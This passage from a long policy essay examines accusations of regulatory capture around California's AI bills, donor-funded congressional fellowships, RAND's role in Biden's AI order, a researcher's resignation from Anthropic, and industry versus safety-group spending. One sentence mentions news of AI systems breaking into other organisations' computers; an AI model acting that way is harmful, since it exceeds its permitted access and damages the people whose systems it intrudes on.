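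Anthropic asked for extensive changes to the bill in July 2024. In August it wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says Anthropic "waffled". That is a fair description of the letters, but the amendments matter more. As Anthropic had asked, Wiener limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened and dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic's clearest influence on the bill was therefore to weaken it, whether or not the changes were wise.

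The Frontier Model Division had drawn a more specific accusation of capture from a commenter on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter. The commenter pointed out that AI companies would be paying the division's staff, and called the likely result "textbook regulatory capture". American drug regulators also depend partly on fees from the companies whose products they review, and people have worried about that arrangement for decades. For SB 1047, this concern was that the regulator would be too lenient, whereas most of the start-ups' allies feared it would be too strict.

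Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he feared it would give the public a false sense of security. Supporters had argued for months that the bill would spare small companies, but Newsom treated this as a defect.

### The rumour about jailing founders

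During the campaign against SB 1047, some investors spread the claim that the bill could send start-up founders or software developers to jail. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned in a letter that developers could go to prison for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software.

The rumour had a basis in earlier drafts, which required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had followed the law. But a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false, so nobody could have gone to jail for a mistaken forecast. The requirement also applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which very few start-up founders could afford. Wiener removed it in August 2024, and the bill that reached Newsom provided for civil penalties only.

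Critics often accuse the safety movement of winning laws by frightening people. Here, investors who opposed a law frightened founders with a danger that was not in its text. It would be inconsistent to object to this tactic only when one side uses it.

### What compliance costs do to small companies

A more serious argument is that large AI companies could benefit from safety laws because the cost of compliance is harder for small competitors to bear. Suppose a hypothetical law costs every AI company $1 million a year for staff, tests and lawyers. A firm with revenue of $10 million would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, which may be its entire profit. A firm with revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.0015 per cent, or 1/6,500 of the small firm's share. The large firm might be willing to pay $1 million to be rid of a competitor, and it could support the law without saying anything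 untrue about safety.

If the law exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 does for its main duties, the small firm pays nothing while the large one still pays the hypothetical $1 million, which gives the small firm a slight advantage. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is also $1 million. A company that large would barely notice such a fine, so the law may well be too weak to change what the largest developers do.

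Even exempt start-ups may bear some of the cost, because many build their products on a large developer's model and the developer may pass its costs on to them. If the large firm in the example spread its $1 million cost evenly over its sales, a start-up that paid it $2 million a year would pay only about $31 more. It would hurt the start-up much more if the developer delayed a model or switched off a feature because of legal concerns.

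Open-weight models present a harder problem because, as Ball explains, their developers often cannot monitor how people use them or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. A duty of reasonable care could therefore make a company such as Meta stop publishing its best models. Start-ups that the law exempted would then lose a free alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic for access to their closed models. The final version of SB 1047 reduced this danger by making a firm responsible for its own version of a model once it had spent more than $10 million on further training, but the original developer could still have been liable for what people did with cheaper modifications. SB 53 requires publication and reporting, which cost an open-weight developer about as much as any other developer.

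Opponents also fear that rules that exempt small companies today will cover them later. Ball cites SB 1047 as among the laws whose thresholds the technology would overtake. This is a good objection to a limit based on computing power alone, but the bill also had a cost test. If the price of computing halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million, and a model trained that way would no longer be covered. SB 53's main duties depend on a company's revenue, so a small company does not become subject to them just because its models improve. Ball would rather regulate companies than models, partly because thresholds based on training did not cover newer "reasoning" models that were clearly among the most advanced.

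Lawmakers could still lower the thresholds. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions, and a legislature that has already set up a reporting system may find it easy to extend. Dickinson makes the related complaint that regulators of fast-moving technology write rules before anyone has settled which questions the rules should answer. Lawmakers would have to hold another public vote to extend SB 53, though, and start-ups could fight the change then.

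In his study of truck weights, Stigler looked for features that a rule's stated purpose could not explain. SB 53's revenue threshold is such a feature, because a company with very little revenue could train an extremely dangerous model and still escape the law's main duties and fines. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised billions of dollars and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure in such a case. But it favours newcomers over established firms, whereas capture in Stigler's sense would have favoured the established firms.

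### Sacks, Clark and the charge against Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. On 14 October David Sacks, an investor advising President Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

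Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, described himself as both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it. Clark compared AI systems to mysterious creatures rather than predictable machines. He replied to Sacks that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company wanted a federal standard and would gladly work with Sacks on one. He told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Dario Amodei added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also said that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

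Amodei's second point is stronger than his first. A company can value start-ups as customers and still prefer that none of them compete with it. But anyone can check the exemption in the statute, and it contradicts the claim that SB 53 burdens small firms. Sacks also gave no evidence that Anthropic was responsible for the hundreds of bills introduced by state legislators. Most concerned issues such as deepfakes, chatbots for children and automated hiring, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings.

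A better argument against Anthropic is that SB 53 helps it against other large companies. One expert told Wei and colleagues that big firms may want the law to codify what they already do, because they then avoid new spending while forcing "competitors … to be operating at that level". This describes SB 53 quite well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the law required them, and Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices it already followed. The law guaranteed that Anthropic's rivals could not save money by dropping their frameworks, and it brought Anthropic some flattering publicity as the responsible company.

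That gain is real, but the companies at a disadvantage are among the richest in the world, and they only have to publish a plan and follow it. The public may also gain if the plans are good. An accuser would still have to show that the law made the public worse off.

The same scrutiny should apply to Sacks, who had co-founded Craft Ventures, a technology investment firm, and opposed state rules for the industry while holding a government position. He supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, neither man's interests prove capture, though Sacks had the advantage of speaking from inside the government. In 2026 he extended the charge and accused leading AI companies of forming a cartel.

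### How companies influence the rules

Most of the accusations about SB 1047 and SB 53 assume that companies seek strict rules. Wei and colleagues asked experts whether they saw this happening. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States: two current or former congressional staff members, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer showed the expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two team members then classified the answers independently.

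Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics through funding and computing power in 10, and companies withholding or selecting information in 9. One expert said politicians adopt the views of the "cool tech CEO" because they want to be near him, and this may partly explain Altman's warm reception in 2023.

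Most of the experts worried that companies would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use AI rules against competitors. One of them thought developers were not yet trying to do this, because they had not succeeded commercially. Another said the worry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

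The first of those reasons is weaker now, because the leading developers earn enormous sums and have a position to defend. The sample is also small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew. Showing the experts a list of mechanisms probably led them to mention more mechanisms. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research institute that has received money from donors close to the safety movement, so a sceptic might expect him to treat the movement leniently. But he and his colleagues were studying companies, and their main finding agrees with that of Birhane and colleagues, who have no sympathy for the movement.

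Some of the experts' concerns apply to the safety movement's closest allies in industry. One expert said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promises stronger precautions as its models become more capable, "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". SB 53 supports this point, because it requires each large developer to write its own framework and then comply with it. Yew and Judge (2025) warned of something close to this in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. When a company has shaped the accepted idea of good practice, the law will rarely require much more than the company already does.

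The philosopher Thomas Metcalf made the most direct argument that AI safety is highly vulnerable to regulatory capture, in a 2025 article, *AI safety and regulatory capture*. According to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, he gives three main reasons: the subject is so technical that officials depend on the companies for knowledge, the stakes are so high that people will accept costly rules, and a few large firms already hold most of the power. He also reviews proposals for reducing this risk and finds them inadequate.

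Metcalf's reasons for expecting capture are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion than he suggests. If officials depend on companies for information, companies can use this to obtain loose rules as easily as strict ones. The enormous stakes also make a failure to regulate more harmful. Metcalf writes that he is arguing for caution, and legislators could address much of his concern by writing exemptions into the law and paying for their own experts.

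Some evidence suggests that written submissions are not the main route for capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies in 40 consultations related to AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its accuracy against documents they had annotated by hand. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. But Tran and colleagues could not observe the private meetings and dinners that Wei's experts described, and companies that can speak to officials in person have less need to cite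 evidence in writing.

### OpenAI's reversals and two more California bills

OpenAI's position on state laws has changed with the political situation. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That August it urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had joined federal or European arrangements. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, three and a half years after proposing a licensing agency.

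A national law can serve honest purposes. Fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies most, as the compliance example suggests, and a federal agency could probably hire better experts than most states. The argument for one becomes suspicious when a company asks Congress to cancel state laws before writing a replacement, because the replacement may never come. Whether OpenAI's latest proposal would protect the public better depends on whether it would override stronger state laws. Political spending by companies and their opponents will partly influence whether it does.

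OpenAI and Anthropic have also both backed two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to be certified would get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their models. The design closely resembles a proposal in a paper by Ball to protect certified companies from liability when customers misuse their models. At the time, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted the bill.

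Jack Clark also helped develop the idea behind SB 813. He and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had been writing since 2019 about a market in which private regulators compete for clients under government supervision. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) again defends the idea, presenting it as a remedy for governments' lack of technical knowledge and the lack of democratic control over industry standards. Their version would require companies to buy the services of one of these regulators, whereas SB 813 would have made this voluntary.

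SB 813 fits the capture charge better than SB 1047 does, because it would offer developers protection from lawsuits and the two best-known developers supported it. SB 1047 would have exposed large developers to lawsuits, and most of them fought it. Under SB 813, people harmed by a certified company's model would find it harder to win compensation. Certifiers would also depend on developers for their income, so a strict certifier might lose clients to a lenient one, as happened with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball recognises this danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it, with the government authorising and overseeing the certifiers.

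The safety movement might also gain jobs and influence from a law that creates demand for certificates, because many of the people able to evaluate the most advanced models belong to it. Critics who consider only how such a law would help start-ups' rivals have mostly missed this. It is a good reason to ask who would sit on the certifiers' boards and who had funded them.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is a smaller matter. As introduced, it would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and it would let the public report misconduct. It might keep some newcomers out of auditing, but it would not keep anyone out of building AI. Established developers could like it simply because they want audits that customers and courts will trust. It would also make a scheme like SB 813 harder to abuse, because auditors would answer to someone other than the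 companies that pay them.

The two companies' support still does not prove capture. A legal shield may be justified if it persuades developers to accept inspections that no law now requires, and SB 1047's supporters had failed to get mandatory audits past the governor. The best evidence would be the certifiers' records of how often they refused certificates to large developers. Regular refusals would show that the shield had led to real scrutiny, but if certifiers approved nearly everyone, injured people would have given up some of their legal rights for very little.

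## Donors, fellowships and advocacy groups in Washington

A few very rich donors who fear catastrophe, like companies, spend money on AI policy. They pay for research, train people for government jobs and support advocacy groups. Critics called this a hidden influence campaign in late 2023, when Politico reported on staff and research that one foundation had paid for, and again in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned.

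### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings that the three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

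The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began as an Open Philanthropy project. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, and then they and the host offices choose one another. Horizon pays most of them $105,000 a year for one or two years. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the first call for applications, described such programmes as fairly common in Washington and gave older examples in science and health.

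Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence is too strong. Open Philanthropy published the cost of the 2022 programme, $2,869,940, and listed the fellows by name with their host organisations. Horizon also has a public list. A senator could easily have learned who was paying an adviser in the office, though a voter would have had little reason to look.

Horizon's funding has since become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists gifts of $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without the filings naming them. Zwetsloot had said Open Philanthropy would be one funder among several. But Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in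 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

Fellows brief their employers, draft text and suggest whom to consult, but they cannot vote on bills or sign regulations. Zwetsloot said that the fellows and their hosts decide what they work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and several have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

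These replies address the suspicion that donors give the fellows orders, but not the subtler worry that a foundation doesn't need to give orders if it can choose who gets trained. According to the 2021 announcement, the programme's purpose was to enlarge the community of people who work where American policy meets Open Philanthropy's longtermist concerns. An aide who tells a senator which dangers deserve a hearing has some influence over the agenda. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting as a way companies shape AI policy, and it would be inconsistent to worry about it only when companies do it.

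Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, but it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Stretton's principle is sensible. Fellows should probably keep away from decisions that could enrich whoever pays them, but that is hard to enforce when the money comes from an anonymous account.

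It is hard to find a law that the fellows brought about. The clearest candidate concerns exports of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists want to restrict. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 that would make chip companies serve American customers first. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Conservatives worried about China wanted the same restrictions, so Banks may have needed no persuading. Congress never adopted the licences that Blumenthal backed, and he had heard Altman propose them at a hearing he chaired in May 2023.

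### RAND and President Biden's AI order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research institute that works mainly for the federal government, had helped write President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee that oversees technology, raised the matter in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety. Matheny had told his staff shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses had informed a key executive action. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later said that Matheny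 had no role in writing the order. These accounts conflict about how much RAND contributed, but not about whether it took part.

The timing of the donations looks bad. In the month Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Part of the money went to a technology policy training programme. Cruz put the foundation's gifts for the year at $16 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later $6 million gift, also for Matheny to spend at his discretion. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated Politico's description of Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House. But the foundation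 published these gifts itself, and RAND did not depend on them, since it takes in several hundred million dollars a year.

Cruz's most specific evidence is that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott gave to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. This suggests that RAND was influential. It also shows that Alstott made his case openly, to senators who could challenge him, six weeks before the order was signed.

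Other parts of the letter are careless. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, but Matheny had left it in December 2023. The second mistake matters less than it seems, because Matheny was still a trustee while RAND was advising on the order. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but he was helping to oversee a company that the order would regulate. He should at least have stayed out of RAND's work on the order, and he did if RAND's statement is accurate.

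Cruz believed the order would protect established companies. But a duty to report test results is a much weaker barrier to competitors than a licence, and this one applied only to very large models. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while working in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Buchanan advised Biden on AI. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost.

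Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them in a 2025 letter, but Biden had first imposed them more than two years earlier, so the letter shows only that the company liked the policy. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff, and pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

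### Donors who also own part of Anthropic

Two of the movement's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both have funded groups that campaign for AI rules, which would affect the value of their shares.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Anthropic's founders have also promised to donate most of their wealth, and many employees are likely to give to AI safety. Groups that hope for this money may criticise Anthropic less, even if nobody asks them to. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic may also prefer funding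 research the company can use to funding campaigns to shut it down.

This is a more believable danger than secret instructions. But it would tend to make safety groups gentler towards Anthropic and less alarmed about its products, whereas the critics' theory in September 2026 was that Anthropic's investors were paying people to spread alarm.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in their race to build superintelligence. Coxon was almost unknown, but within about a day his post had more than 115 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders had cited it in support of a bill, announced five days earlier, to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

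Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only four months of it at Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he kept his OpenAI shares, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* noted.

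David Sacks, the investor who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, argued on the *All-In* podcast that the resignation was an orchestrated operation. He drew on work by Parker Thayer, an investigator who traced the first people to share the post. Alexander Muse, who largely agrees with Sacks, gives the fullest version of their case in his newsletter, Amuse on X.

The first claim concerns the press. The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 p.m., 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so Sacks is almost certainly right that somebody told the paper in advance. But people who want coverage often brief a reporter under embargo, and the timing doesn't show who did so here. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) gives a French translation of podcast remarks that match Sacks's claims, in which the speaker argues that the Journal would not normally give such treatment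 to a fairly junior employee. Newspapers had been covering AI danger all summer, though, and a researcher who gives up his shares to warn of extinction is an obvious story.

Thayer adds a list of who shared the post first. Three professional advocates shared it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had campaigned for SB 53; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. A member of Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff followed about 27 minutes after Coxon posted. Anyone can check these times against the public posts. The advocates probably knew about the post beforehand, but this is an inference.

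Coxon has confirmed much of it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his message. He also told Fox News host Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. These statements are consistent only if he meant that nobody directed him. His critics would have had much less to use against him if he had mentioned the advice on the first day.

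The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, publishes the grants it recommends. By Muse's reading of the 2025 list, the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode, more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute. The list connects the fund to the employers of only two of the three advocates. The third, Wildeford, works for the AI Policy Network, a different organisation from the AI Policy Institute, and a grant to the institute is not evidence of a grant to the network.

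Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. The only evidence for this is that Coxon once held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a centre for people interested in politics and technology, and in 2022 received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme funded by Good Ventures. Muse declined to endorse the claim, writing that these facts "fit either story".

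None of this explains why the post spread so far. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon was repeating a warning others had given for years. The same advocates, backed by the same donors, had promoted many of those earlier warnings, and the public mostly ignored them. Three well-connected accounts can help a post start spreading, but they cannot supply 115 million views. News of AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers had probably made people more willing to listen.

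Sacks had a stronger point when he asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon brought no documents, and when Wired asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." His warning was a forecast about where competition would lead, and it is best judged as one. Both admirers and critics have called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the label.

### Shared funding and direction

Muse concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post." He argues that the groups are not independent because their money comes from people who own part of Anthropic. It is reasonable to tell readers about these financial ties, but they do not come close to showing that a donor controls the groups.

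The shared funding also fits an innocent explanation. Tallinn believes that AI might kill everyone, so he looks for organisations that believe it too. They react in the same way to the same news, as trade unions do after a factory closes. To show that he directs them, an accuser would need evidence that agreement doesn't explain, such as an instruction, a payment for a particular post, or a group that changed its position when its donor did.

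The groups' demands also fit badly with a plan to enrich Anthropic's shareholders. Sanders's bill would stop Anthropic's most important work, and Coxon's post accused the company of recklessness while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Muse argues that rules would shut out smaller firms and developers of open-weight models, and some rules might, but an investor who wanted only to protect his stake would have had cheaper and safer ways to do so.

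### What the two sides spend

Opponents of AI regulation are also well funded. Their largest political fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC, or a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said the gift was a way of "trying to raise the salience" of the policy debate.

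| Money | Amount | Are the donors public? |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures to Horizon, 2023 | $11.8 million | Yes, but some later gifts came through anonymous accounts |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND, 2023 | $16 million | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Encode and the AI Futures Project, 2025 | Over $2.5 million | Yes |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, 2026 | $20 million | Anthropic announced its gift, but the group need not name its other donors |
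| Leading the Future, from August 2025 | Over $100 million | Yes, in federal filings |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2022 | Nearly $69 million | Yes |

Leading the Future spends its money on elections, whereas Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND supported research and training. Lazzaro's lobbying total covers everything the five companies want from Congress, including on taxes and competition law. Among the AI developers, OpenAI increased its lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic increased its from $280,000 to $720,000, MIT Technology Review reported.

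The safety movement also has substantial funding. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, which is more than any amount in the table, though the money was spread over many years and mostly supported technical work. The industry has a clear advantage in election spending. Anthropic's gift also makes it hard to speak of two sides, because one AI company is paying to oppose a fund that a competitor's president helped create.

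### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers had subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, while defending it against Elon Musk's lawsuit. The nonprofits included Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that covered his private messages with California legislators about SB 53.

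OpenAI suspected that Musk was secretly funding the campaign against its plan to restructure. The suspicion had some basis in Encode's case, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the plan. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was fair to ask who was funding such groups, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, a state bill. But OpenAI's demand for messages about the bill went well beyond asking about Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the demand "doesn't seem great".

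OpenAI acted within its rights, because anyone involved in a lawsuit may ask outsiders for evidence, and a judge can narrow or cancel the request. Still, a subpoena is harder to refuse than a fellow's advice or a donor's grant, because a court can punish anyone who ignores it, and small groups have to pay a lawyer to object. OpenAI's theory is relevant to Sacks's because, a year earlier, OpenAI had named a different billionaire as Encode's hidden patron.

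### Who promotes the backlash

After Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking safety groups as doomers, extremists or agents of the left. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated where these attacks came from by collecting more than 10,000 posts through keyword searches, with help from AI tools. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks and sorted their posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a cult or claiming that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. Every theme became much more common immediately after the resignation.

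He concluded that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had produced or spread much of the backlash. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. He also named Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that does not disclose its donors. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

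Johnston is a party to this dispute, since he campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation the year before. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some of their most active critics have no known connection to the industry. A few of these critics are on the left and regard talk of AI's dangers as advertising for AI companies.

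His evidence has the same weakness as Thayer's. Keyword searches for attacks on safety groups will find the people who make them most often, and many of them will have a business or political stake in the outcome. A sudden increase in attacks after a famous resignation would be expected even if nobody had planned it. Johnston shows that industry figures were prominent in the backlash and shared interests and funders, but like Thayer, he has not shown that anyone gave orders. Anyone convinced by one of these investigations has similar reason to accept the other.

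### Answers to the four questions

Both networks mostly acted within their legal authority. Congress allowed nonprofits to pay for government staff, and the Supreme Court allowed unlimited independent spending on elections. Unlike the other participants, the White House controls public agencies that can reward or punish the groups it criticises.

Neither network is fully open about its funding. Contrary to the usual account, Leading the Future has to report its donors, while Public First Action does not. Horizon has taken millions of dollars through accounts that conceal the giver. Safety groups that say they have nothing to hide could fix this by naming the original donors, and so could Alliance for the Future.

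Industry donors would gain more obviously from winning, since weaker rules would save their companies money. Safety donors would gain influence, and those with a stake in Anthropic might also gain money, depending on the rules. Fellows and advocates on both sides also have jobs because of the dispute.

Nobody elects a donor, so neither network answers to the public directly. The public can control what officials do with the advice and the money. A senator can ignore a fellow or send one home, just as Trump cancelled the order that RAND had helped with. Legislators find it much harder to ignore a super PAC. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. Other legislators who were thinking of sponsoring such a law could see that they might be targeted too. Public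 First Action also spends on elections, so opponents of AI rules may face the same pressure.

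## Proposals for a worldwide halt or a single decisive act

Voters can replace a senator who took bad advice from a fellow, and Congress can change campaign finance rules. Some safety writers have discussed measures that would be much harder to reverse, including constant surveillance of whole populations, a ban on advanced AI that governments would enforce by bombing, and one group using its own AI to disable everyone else's. These ideas are the best evidence accelerationists have for their claim that the safety movement leads to tyranny. But the accusers usually treat the measures as one plan, though they differ greatly in who would act and under what limits.

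### The fear of a world government

Marc Andreessen expected AI to prevent many common causes of death, so he wrote in his October 2023 manifesto that impeding it "is a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. He also described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that had lasted six decades under names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that this list of enemies spoiled what could have been a powerful argument about the harm of slowing down. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen also counted regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among the enemies. He had the same worry when he compared AI licensing to the bootleggers and Baptists. He thought centralised systems neglect individuals because nothing forces them not to.

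Effective accelerationists (e/acc), an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism, share Andreessen's distrust of central control. In *AI doomers will doom us*, the blogger Haldar explains how alarm about AI might lead to such control. A moratorium would need inspectors in every data centre and chips that report their owners' activities, which he thinks would subject companies and citizens to "an all-seeing police state".

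Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has made the charge in religious terms. In lectures in 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", Reason (2025) reported. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's legionnaires, because he believed they wanted a world government to stop science.

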